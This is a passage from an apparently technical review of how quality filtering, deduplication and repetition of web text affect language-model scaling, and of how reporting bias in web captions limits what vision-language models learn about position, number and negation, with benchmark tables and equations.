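The raw sample went from the worst of the six datasets with little compute to the best with enough compute. The smallest model never did as well on it as on most of the filtered sets, however long it trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the raw sample than on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models did so earlier. The largest model reached the lowest loss, 3.37, on the raw sample, where loss was still falling as models grew. Scores on three simple question-answering tests followed roughly the same pattern,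 with more scatter.

Surprisingly, the raw sample outperformed even the English-filtered set, although the test text was in English and the filter had removed more than two thirds of the sample as foreign. Its advantage over DCLM-Baseline is less surprising, because that set had only 14 million tokens, few enough for a model with a billion parameters to memorise. To check this, Mohri and colleagues increased that set to 100 million tokens without enlarging the raw sample. The raw sample still did better, but it was still almost seven times as large.

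The researchers then deliberately made the data worse in two tests. In one, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and added documents made of them. In the other, they shuffled the words in further documents from Common Crawl and added up to eight times as much of this text as the sample contained. Both additions harmed the smallest model. Larger models trained with the random strings did nearly as well as those trained without them, and a small amount (20 percent) helped slightly.

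After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with the shuffled documents than without them, except at the largest dose, where it was still improving when training ended. Even out of order, a document that contains both "France" and "Paris" suggests that the two are connected. Eleven billion tokens amount to 16 passes over the original sample, so the choice was between a scrambled document the model had not seen and an intact one it had already seen many times. Goyal and colleagues' experiment involved the same trade-off.

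### How capacity and false text limit the result

Mohri and colleagues explain the importance of size with their small linear network, which has to learn several tasks at once. If it has room for $r$ tasks, its lowest possible error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

$$\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the strengths of the tasks in descending order. A task's strength increases with its frequency in the data. If two useful tasks have strengths 3 and 1 and a junk task has strength 2, a network with room for two will learn the strongest useful task and the junk, and lose the other useful task. Filtering out the junk would save it. A network with room for three learns everything, so the filter makes no difference. The result assumes unlimited data, and it also assumes that the tasks have clearly different inputs.

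False statements in otherwise normal text, which Mohri and colleagues concede would do harm at any scale, violate the second assumption. They derive how much a filter can help in this case. Let $p$ be the share of relevant examples that are right, and let the filter keep a share $c$ of the right ones and $w$ of the wrong ones. When the model answers by a vote among those examples, the filter lowers the loss by

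$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{w}{c}\right)$$

In Mohri and colleagues' check of astronomy questions, about 94 percent of the documents that took a side supported the right answer. A perfect filter ($w = 0$) would lower the loss by only 0.07, while a bad filter that kept wrong documents twice as often as right ones would raise it by about 0.06. If only 60 percent of the documents were right, a perfect filter would lower the loss by 0.51. Filtering for truth therefore helps most on subjects where falsehoods are common, but they were uncommon in the four exam subjects that the researchers checked. Even medical genetics, the worst of the four, had 12 documents supporting the right answer for every one contradicting it.

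### Larger samples need much longer training

The sample in the main experiment was tiny compared with the web, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw text and RefinedWeb with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With the 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook the best result from RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens (roughly 0.7 billion tokens of training), three passes over 2 billion (6 billion), and ten passes over 10 billion (100 billion). The largest sample was 15 times the size of the smallest, but it took about 150 times as much training for raw text to overtake RefinedWeb.

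Larger models needed fewer passes to reach the crossing point, but the 80-million-parameter model never reached it on the 10-billion-token sample. Training for more than about 100 passes began to raise the loss, so a model that has not crossed by then may never do so. The effect therefore appears in larger samples only if model size and training time also grow. For the whole of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that it would require around $10^{30}$ operations, thousands of times more than the largest training runs they cite.

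### Ten passes over strictly filtered text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which is roughly the top tenth of RefinedWeb by quality score. One model made ten passes over DCLM-Baseline and another made one pass over RefinedWeb, so both processed the same number of tokens. The strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline gave better average scores on 22 tasks across a wide range of training budgets.

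The result depended on a training setting called weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder. The table shows scores for a model with 12.6 billion parameters that processed 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline in every run, so more passes mean less distinct text.

| Passes | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
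| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the standard weight decay, ten passes over the same text scored 6.1 points lower than one pass over new text of the same quality. Doubling the weight decay cut the gap to 2.7 points, less than DCLM-Baseline's advantage over RefinedWeb. An experiment that doesn't adjust such settings will understate how well repetition, and so filtering, can work. Mohri and colleagues did adjust weight decay, so this can't explain why their results differ.

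The amount of distinct text per parameter explains more. A third study, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared one pass over raw Common Crawl text with 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, again with equal compute, and the raw text gave better results. The table gives this ratio for all three studies.

| Study and model | Stricter set, tokens per parameter | Looser set, tokens per parameter | Tokens processed per parameter | Better set |
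|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 12.6 billion parameters | 2 | 20 | 20 | Stricter |
| Jha and colleagues, 80 million | 0.6 | 20 | 20 | Looser |
| Mohri and colleagues, 1 billion, small sample | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.7 or more | Looser |
| Mohri and colleagues, 1 billion, large sample | 1.3 | 10 | 100 or more | Looser |

Fang and colleagues trained for the usual length for a model of that size (about 20 tokens per parameter) and had 2 tokens of strictly filtered text per parameter. Jha and colleagues trained for equally long, but on a much smaller set repeated 32 times. Mohri and colleagues' large sample had an amount of filtered text closer to Fang and colleagues', and models trained on the raw text needed at least five times as much training per parameter to overtake those trained on the filtered text.

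The less filtered datasets also differ between the studies. Fang and colleagues used RefinedWeb, which had already been filtered to remove 87 percent of the crawl, so their result doesn't show how raw text would perform. They also accept that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues agree with them on this point.

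None of these comparisons shows that an example of raw text is as good as an example of filtered text. When Jha and colleagues mixed the two in different proportions and kept the number of passes over the data equal, more filtered text always gave a lower loss. Raw text did better only when the alternative was heavy repetition, and they expect that a moderately strict filter would have beaten both extremes.

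Jha and colleagues mainly study the mixture of experts, a design that many recent language models share. Such a model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it has far more parameters in total than it uses at any moment. Mohri and colleagues tested only ordinary models and named this design as a possible exception. Jha and colleagues found that it tolerates less repetition. An ordinary model with 80 million parameters could repeat its data about eight times with little harm. Mixtures with the same number of parameters per token got noticeably worse at four repeats, and at 32 they did worse than the ordinary model, even though they did better when trained on new text.

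The damage from repeating data depended on the total number of parameters, including the inactive ones, so strict filtering starts to hurt mixture-of-experts models sooner. Stronger measures against memorising helped these models stay ahead even beyond 64 repeats, but no method matched the results from new text.

A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues included more copies of documents that scored higher on quality. In one test they built a training set of 138 billion tokens from a pool of 280 billion, many of them duplicates. A random selection that preserved the duplicates led to an average score of 34.1. Keeping only the best documents, at about three copies each, raised it to 40.4, and a sliding scale of up to five copies raised it to 41.2. With trillions of tokens to choose from, taking one copy of each top document worked best, so repetition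 was useful only when good new text ran short.

### What a quality classifier selects

The studies also measured success differently. Mohri and colleagues mostly measured how well a model predicts text, while Fang and colleagues mostly measured how well it answers test questions. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a filter can improve one of these measures and worsen the other.

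They studied filters like the last stage of DCLM-Baseline. A developer picks a small reference set of good text, trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web text, and keeps the web documents that look most like the reference set to the classifier. An ideal classifier would give document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are how common such a document is in the reference set and on the web. The score depends on the ratio of the two, so a document can rank highly because it is rare on the web. Say that plain explanations make up 40 percent of both collections, and worked exam answers make up 10 percent of the reference set but only 1 percent of the web. The explanations get a score of 0.5 and the exam answers 0.91. A strict filter will keep the exam answers and drop the explanations,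 which are four times as common in the text that it was supposed to imitate.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered to different degrees. They always had enough text to avoid repetition, so their results show the effect of selection alone. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With most reference sets, though, the loss on the reference text fell and then rose as filtering became stricter. In two cases, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than models trained on unfiltered web text.

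Another experiment used a reference set built large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1 percent on the science questions, while a model trained on the top 1 percent of the web, as chosen by a classifier that used the set as its reference, scored 53.8 percent. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set as well, by favouring the parts of it that least resemble ordinary web pages. Those parts also happen to resemble the test questions.

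They then asked whether such a score measures quality in a more general sense. If one dataset is really cleaner than another, training on it should help a model predict even the dirtier text. This mostly held when the noise was shuffled word order, but not when the classifier had ranked the documents. They conclude that the classifier's score has more to do with style and subject than with general quality.

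A strict filter may therefore look better in studies that use test questions than in studies that measure loss on broad collections of text. This probably explains part of the gap between Fang and colleagues' results and Mohri and colleagues', but not all of it, since Mohri and colleagues saw similar trends on their own question-answering tests.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressively filtering Common Crawl to favour one kind of text made a language model worse at a wide range of tasks. He suspected that the filter's score was only a rough measure of usefulness, and that filtering too strictly by it selected text for the wrong qualities.

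If that's right, a better score might recover good text that filters discard. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) tried this at Amazon in *Unlocking Latent Value*. They took web text from just below the top quality tier and selected documents by several properties, such as how much reasoning they contain and whether they will stay useful for years. Models trained on this selection did better than models trained on the unfiltered top tier, by 6.7 percent on reasoning and 13.7 percent on coding, as measured by their loss on the correct answers. Gains on general knowledge were much smaller, and the strictest selections did worst there. So quality filters discard valuable text, as Mohri and colleagues say, but a second filter worked well for recovering it at ordinary training lengths.

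### Cleaning, slopes and duplicates

If a filter only shifted the scaling curve up or down, researchers could compare filters in small experiments and trust the ranking. Bansal and colleagues found roughly this in machine translation, where filtering left the slope unchanged. The ranking of filters was also fairly stable in DataComp, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between sizes.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found otherwise for language models. They made 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite documents. Then they trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to each version. The table shows how the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ changed as they added successive cleaning steps.

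| Cleaning steps so far | $B$ | $\beta$ | Reduction in the data term with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on how predictable the text is | 1,537 | 0.23 | 41% |
| Obscene pages removed | 643 | 0.18 | 34% |
| Garbled text and stray code removed | 442 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Exact duplicates removed | 157 | 0.16 | 31% |

Cleaning lowered $B$, which reduces the loss at any given size, but it also lowered $\beta$, so additional data helped less. Many of the curves crossed, so a filter that performs best in a small experiment may not do so in a large one. The best choice also depends on whether the developer is short of data, parameters or compute.

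This fits the idea that cleaning matters less at scale, but the fitted constants are too uncertain to locate the point where the curves cross. The least cleaned version would catch up with the most cleaned one at about 140 trillion tokens, based on the data term alone. Rounding errors in the two exponents could move that figure to 2 trillion or 30,000 trillion. The fitted floor $E$ for the version without exact duplicates was 0.05, which would mean that a large enough model could predict web text almost perfectly. That can't be right, and it casts doubt on projections far beyond the sizes tested.

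Removing duplicates gave the largest gains. Exact deduplication removed only 17 percent of the text, yet according to the fitted curves a model then needed about 100 times less compute to reach the same loss. Even if the true factor is much smaller, this matters for the no-filtering reading, because Mohri and colleagues used small random samples of the web, which contain far fewer duplicates than the whole archive would. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33 percent of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83 percent of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't expect it to change their conclusions, because their models read everything many times anyway.

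Repeating a whole dataset ten times is different from repeating a few pages hundreds of times. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted a tenth of each training run to repeated documents and varied how many documents shared that tenth. Repeating a large set a few times did little harm, and repeating a tiny set thousands of times usually did less harm than repeating a medium-sized set fewer times. At the worst point, about 155 repeats for their largest model (344 million parameters), the loss was only a few percent higher than without repetition. But loss falls so slowly with compute that a run without repeats could have reached the same loss with two thirds of the computation.

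The number of repeats that did the most harm also fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters. Boilerplate and copied articles that a small model can read hundreds of times without much damage may therefore waste a good deal of a larger model's training. Chudnovsky and colleagues tested only exact copies and fairly small models, but their results give developers who no longer filter for quality a reason to keep removing duplicates.

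## What web captions leave out, and whether more data fills the gap

Filtering changes which captions a model trains on, and repetition changes how often it trains on them, but neither can add a detail that is missing from all the captions collected. A larger scrape might add it, if a few people mention it in their captions. The effect of scale therefore depends on what is wrong with web captions and why.

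### Which faults can cancel

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from the web collection LAION by hand for *T-MARS*. Only 3.7 percent of the captions had nothing to do with their image, typically because of a missing image link. If these mismatches are random, Pareek and colleagues' theory of swapped captions implies that about 8 percent more data would make up for them.

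Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, made a similar estimate automatically. They listed 4,029 concepts from common tests of image models, had a tagging model look for them in each image, and searched the caption for the same words. Image and caption shared no concept in 5.3 percent of pairs in LAION-400M and 36 percent of pairs in a collection of Flickr photographs. Not all of these pairs are mismatched, because a caption like "at the game today!" may well belong to its photograph without naming anything in it. LAION's figure is also low partly because its filter had already dropped the pairs that CLIP scored badly.

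File names and stock phrases also largely cancel out. A contrastive model learns little from "free shipping" if the phrase is equally common with shoes, lamps and toys. Text written for search engines is more harmful because shops choose it to suit the product. If sellers of tortoise-shell glasses add "tortoise" to attract searches, the same wrong word keeps appearing with the same kind of picture.

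Alt text can also be right for its readers but misleading for a model. For example, a magnifying glass on a button is correctly labeled "search" because that is what the button does. The more carefully web designers follow accessibility guidelines, the less often they will write "magnifying glass", and a bigger scrape only adds more of these icons labeled "search".

In another 20.7 percent of Maini and colleagues' sample, the only thing in the image that matched the caption was printed text, as on many book covers. Such a caption is correct, but a model can match it by reading the text, so it learns little about what things look like. The researchers started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and added different kinds of image-caption pairs. Pairs that matched only through printed text lowered accuracy on ten ImageNet categories about as much as mismatched pairs did. Removing a bad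 pair of either kind helped about three times as much as adding a good one. Every run had the same number of training steps, so some of the harm came from bad pairs taking up steps that could have been used for good ones.

They then built a filter that covers up any text in an image, scores what remains against the caption with CLIP, and drops the lower-scoring half of the pairs. On samples of 16, 32 and 64 million LAION pairs, with training time increased in proportion, the filter raised a network's ImageNet accuracy by 3.6, 4.8 and 6.1 points. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores slightly lowered accuracy, probably because CLIP can recognize text in images and gives a high score to a book cover captioned with its title.

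So more data did not reduce this fault, at least over this range. Larger models might, because a page of print looks different from a photograph, and a model with spare capacity can learn both reading and recognition. These pairs are useful to a developer who wants a model to read shop signs.

### Why people leave out the obvious

Captions leave things out because of how people communicate. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about things and how common those things are. They counted phrases in the trillion-word Google corpus that Halevy and colleagues had praised. "Murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". People write about someone's eyes about 390 times as often as about someone's spleen. In 2006 the United States had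 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the corpus mentions plane crashes more than twice as often.

Every sentence behind these counts could be true. The counts mislead only a reader who treats the number of mentions as a measure of how common something is. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, which at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone from that time in its knowledge base was.

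Part of the explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that people give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Writers don't mention that a man has two legs, because readers assume it, but they may well mention that he has one. People also prefer to write about what interests them. A scratch on someone's arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it is seldom worth reporting.

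Kamath and colleagues apply the same reasoning to captions. Someone who posts a picture of two pets is likely to write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" would tell readers more than they need, suggest that the arrangement matters, and leave unclear whose left the writer means. Writing "six cats" requires counting and is rarely more useful than "a group of cats". Writers also have no reason to mention what is absent, for example by adding that the picture contains no parrots.

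What is missing from a picture becomes worth mentioning when the caption has a clear purpose. *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,118 pictures of hazards with captions that list only what is missing, such as a guard on an angle grinder or a nearby fire extinguisher. AI models drafted the captions and people checked them. The captions average 3.5 negation words each, far more than people would write for a holiday photo.

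Text does contain clues to things people don't say outright. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. A model trained on a large body of text may therefore learn general facts that hardly anyone states. But these clues can't show whether the dog in a particular photograph is on the left.

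### How often captions give position, number or absence

Kamath and colleagues measured the omissions by searching four collections of training text for keywords. They used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position; two to ten, in words or digits, for number; "not" and "n't" for negation; and "before" and "after" for time. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they read 100 hits of each kind from each collection and scaled down the counts by the share that were relevant. The table gives the estimated percentage of captions that contain each type of information about something visible in the image.

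| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 2 billion web pairs | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MSCOCO, captions by paid annotators | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training text of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training text of Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are openly available models that answer questions about images. Their training text combines captions with questions and answers, some of it written by people and some by other models.

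About 8.8 percent of LAION's captions seemed to contain a number, but a hand check found that only about one in five of those numbers counted anything in the picture. The caption "london barge race 2 jpg", for example, would be included in the 8.8 percent, although the 2 is part of a file name. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 percent of LAION's captions. Colours are also easier to learn than words like "before", because black shoes and a black horse are black in much the same way, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

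The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the keyword lists are short. They don't include "behind", "next to" or "without", and Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because it mostly appeared in phrases like "on sale". For negation, at least, their figure of 0.8 percent of captions in the larger collection is close to a separate count, cited in *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), which found a negation word in 0.7 percent of LAION-400M's captions.

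The strongest reason to think scale might help is that even 0.1 percent of LAION's 2.3 billion captions is about 2 million, more than the 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet. With ten times the data, the same share would be about 20 million.

### Missing signals and wrong signals

In theory, rare information is enough if it is correct. Suppose that a share $q$ of the people who post a picture of a cat and a dog say which animal is on the left. They always get it right, and they are equally likely to mention it whichever way round the animals are. Let $\pi$ be the share of all pictures in the collection that show a cat to the left of a dog. The caption "a cat left of a dog" then comes with a share $q$ of the pictures that it fits, and makes up $\pi q$ of all captions. For a picture that it fits, the ratio that a contrastive model learns is

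$$r = \frac{q}{\pi q} = \frac{1}{\pi}$$

and for the mirror image it is zero. Because $q$ drops out, an ideal model with unlimited data would learn left from right even if only one person in a thousand ever mentioned it. A missing signal makes learning expensive: to get $m$ useful captions a developer needs $m/q$ pairs, which is a thousand times as many when $q$ is 0.1 percent. Only if nobody mentions the detail is the gap permanent.

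A wrong signal is worse. If half the people who write "left" mean the viewer's left and the other half mean the animals' left, the same caption can appear equally often with both arrangements. Then $r$ is the same for both, and no amount of data will make it possible to tell them apart.

Models probably learn negation poorly from web captions, because people rarely mention an absence, and when they do, the absent thing is often in the picture in some form. For example, the caption "no dogs allowed" is more likely to appear with a drawing of a dog on a sign than with an empty field, so a model trained on it may learn to match "no dogs" with dogs.

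What people leave out also misleads a model that learns from frequencies, as Cyc did. A model that judged the risk of a crash by how often people mention crashes would have the same problem as the polls Meng studied.

Real contrastive training also falls short of the ideal because the model only has to pick out the right caption from a batch. In a batch of 16,384 pairs, as in ALIGN's training, about 16 captions would mention position at LAION's rate. Position helps the model match those captions only if the batch also contains a picture of the same things in a different arrangement, which is unlikely. Kamath and colleagues add that people tend to mention such details only after the main subject, so a model can usually match the caption without them. A larger scrape contains more of these captions in total but doesn't increase the number per batch.

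### Tests on larger models and more data

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale helps in practice. They adapted existing tests into four sets of multiple-choice questions, in which a model picks the caption that fits an image:

- Position: 412 pictures of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other.
- Number: 507 pictures with captions such as "3 light bulbs", and a choice of every count from two to ten.
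- Negation: 800 pictures with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Three name a property that the object has, so only the fourth is correct.
- Time: 200 pictures that show a moment either before or after some event.

The table gives some of their results, in percent correct. OpenCLIP refers to the public CLIP-style models that Cherti and colleagues trained on LAION's data. The models in the lower half generate text.

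| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP, smallest network | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, four other networks | 26.0–28.4 | 48.1–64.1 | 12.3–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| Smallest network, translated captions added | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
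| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5 | 84.6 | 46.4 | 81.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

People scored 100 percent on all four tests. The OpenCLIP models barely beat guessing on position and time, and did much worse than guessing on negation. They seem to ignore the word "not". A model that ignores it picks the description whose property best fits the picture, so it chooses "a chair that is not red" when the chair is red. It gets the answer right only when it fails to recognise the property, so getting better at recognition could lower its score.

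To see the effect of scale, Kamath and colleagues ran the tests on 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in network size, amount of data and length of training. As compute grew, error fell on ImageNet but not on position or time. Error on negation fell very slightly and stayed around 87 percent.

Counting did improve with scale, though the fitted curve would reach human performance only after several more orders of magnitude of compute. This fits the keyword counts, since captions that count something are 17 times as common in LAION as captions that give a position. Most of the misleading numbers in LAION are probably also unrelated to how many things the picture shows, so their errors should cancel out. The counting pictures came from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training, but Kamath and colleagues shortened the original captions to reduce this advantage.

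The 32 models are good evidence that scraping more of the same captions doesn't teach a CLIP-style model about position, but weaker evidence about why. Other researchers blame the training method, because a batch seldom forces the model to tell apart two captions that differ only in a detail. *Know-Thy-Not* cites a theoretical argument that no shared space of image and text vectors can represent both ordinary content and negation, and *Bi-MCQ* (2026) also argues that a shortage of data isn't the only reason models have trouble with negation. If these arguments are right, a CLIP-style model would struggle with negation even if it were trained on plenty of negated captions.

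The share of captions that mention a concept only partly explains how well models that generate text handle it. Molmo's training text mentions position about half as often as LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo did far better on position. One reason may be that its developers also trained it on the coordinates of objects, which the keyword search doesn't count. Nearly doubling LLaVA-1.5's size raised its score on position from 37.6 to 61.7 percent, so a larger model can help even when the captions don't change. But the larger model gained little on counting and time, and got worse at negation.

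*NegVQA* (2025), which tested 20 models on negated questions, also found that size had an uneven effect. As models grew, accuracy on ordinary questions rose steadily, but accuracy on negated ones fell before it rose. This may be because mid-sized models recognise more of the picture than small ones but still overlook the "not", while larger models take it into account.

The closed models were nearly perfect on position, so AI models can learn it. This doesn't show that they learned it through scale, because their developers have not disclosed the training data and may have paid people to describe what web users leave out.

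Adding captions from other languages might also fill the gap if their speakers mentioned different things. Kamath and colleagues tested a model whose training data included web captions translated into English. It did worse than the English-only model on position, number and time, and slightly better on negation. They conclude that speakers of every language omit these details, but a comparison of two models can't establish that, especially since the English-only model had trained on the collection that supplied the counting pictures. Still, the result gives no sign that translation helps.

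### Asking people for the missing details

If captions lack these details because nobody needs them, people should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues gave paid annotators the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for position, number, absence and time. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind of information.

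| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo, part of Molmo's data | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues' own | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions mention counts and positions but not absence or time, and annotators mostly supplied what the instructions mentioned. MSCOCO's instructions forbid descriptions of the past or future, so its score of 2 for time does not quite show what people would write without that rule. The instructions did not forbid negation, which also scored 2, and that score rose to 52 when the researchers asked for it.

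Asking for longer captions was less effective than asking for specific information. In a further test that used MSCOCO's instructions with a 50-word minimum, half of the 50 captions gave a number and a fifth gave a position, about double the earlier rates, but none contained a negation or described what came before or after. When asked for more detail, both people and models tend to add more of what captions already contain.

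Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a full training set this way, but they tested whether changing the mixture helps. They trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples. Its score on the counting test rose from 49.8 to 50.7 percent when 7 percent of the examples involved counting, and to 54.4 percent when 39 percent did, the share that their instructions had produced. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of counting questions, not from the new captions. The gain is small, but both runs used the same number of examples, so it reflects only the change in content.

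### Rare things and unmentioned details

People do name the main subject of a picture, however unusual it is. A rare bird is therefore a different problem from a bird's position on a branch, and more data helps with it, if slowly. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often each of their concepts occurred in both an image and its caption in web collections, and compared this with the accuracy of CLIP-style models on pictures of that concept. The relation was roughly

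$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the number of matching pairs and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and test. Every tenfold increase in $f$ adds the same amount, $b$. For a concept with 10 examples, that takes 90 more, and for a concept with 100,000 it takes 900,000 more.

The pattern held for several networks and datasets. It also held when the researchers removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test pictures, and when they used a collection of artificial images with a different mix of subjects. These checks make it less likely that something other than frequency explains the pattern. Still, the comparison is between different concepts, and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. For example, few people photograph wormsnakes, but wormsnakes also look much like other snakes.

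A scrape ten times larger with the same mix of subjects gives every concept ten times as many examples. It will improve the model's accuracy on wormsnakes, but it also requires collecting enormous numbers of extra pictures of things the model already recognizes well. More than two thirds of the concepts had a negligible share of the examples. Searching for pictures of those concepts would be much more efficient, as would capping the number of pictures of common ones, which is how OpenAI balanced CLIP's data.

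Scraping other parts of the web adds less variety than one might hope. Concept frequencies in four collections, ranging from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs, had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though their makers had gathered and cleaned them in very different ways. Concepts that are rare in one collection therefore tend to be rare in the others.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger networks, though, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the better ones. OpenCLIP's results on position show no such trend.

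### Position, number and absence in 2026

Newer models do much better on many of these tests. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people on questions from ten benchmarks, including one on negation and the source of Kamath and colleagues' position test. With two answers to choose from, people with unlimited time to study the picture were right 81 percent of the time. Six models did better, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. When the researchers restored the full set of answers on four of the benchmarks, including the position test, CLIP-style models fell to the level of guessing.

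One would expect this contrast if web captions alone don't teach position. But the better models also process the image and the question together, unlike CLIP-style models, and nobody outside the companies knows how much purpose-made data the closed models were trained on. Their scores therefore can't show how much of the progress came from scale.

Left and right remain harder for models than other relations, as they were for the models Kamath and colleagues tested. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a model listed as Claude 4.6 was correct about "left of" 76 percent of the time and "right of" 83 percent, compared with 93 percent for "in front of". Models fall further short on tests that require more than naming a relation. On *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which asks models to make predictions about a scene's layout, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58 percent, compared with 87 percent for people.

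Some of that gap may close without any change to the training captions. *Space-X* (2026) describes a system that has a model gather clues from several views and combine them step by step. The system raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 45.9 to 78.6 on tasks about matching views and changing viewpoint.

How well models count depends heavily on how many objects there are and how they look. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on photographs with known counts. With 2 to 10 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number 92 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74 percent. With 8 to 80 objects, the best model reached 52 percent. Yet two of the Gemini models could count up to about 150 black dots on a white background with 80 percent accuracy. These models can evidently count, so their errors on photographs are more likely due to crowding and overlap than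 to a lack of number words in captions.

Mirrors and windows are even harder for models. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can count, for example, the cats in a room when some appear both directly and in a mirror. The best of 40 models answered every question about a scene correctly in 13 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3 percent, compared with 96 percent for people. The scoring is strict, because a typical scene has seven questions and one mistake fails the whole set.

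Absence is still the weakest of the three abilities, even in simple pictures. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 452 photographs to remove an essential part of an ordinary object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked whether the part was visible. Nine models released in 2026 correctly answered no 40 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70 percent. All nine were right about the unedited photographs at least 94 percent of the time, and people noticed the missing part 98 percent of the time.

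A model trained on captions learns that bicycles have handlebars but rarely encounters a description of one without them, so its mistakes are consistent with reporting bias. But they may not come from a lack of information about the picture. Luo and colleagues found that a simple classifier using one open model's internal activity could tell edited photographs from originals better than the model's own answers did, although the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing.

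Better prompts can also recover some of the lost accuracy. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) gave models a one-sentence strategy for each type of negated question, with no further training. With these strategies, the accuracy of one open model with 8 billion parameters rose from 65 to 79 percent on NegVQA's two-choice questions. The model had already learned enough to answer those extra questions but had failed to apply it, and new captions might not fix that.

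## Audits of stereotypes and hateful text in growing datasets

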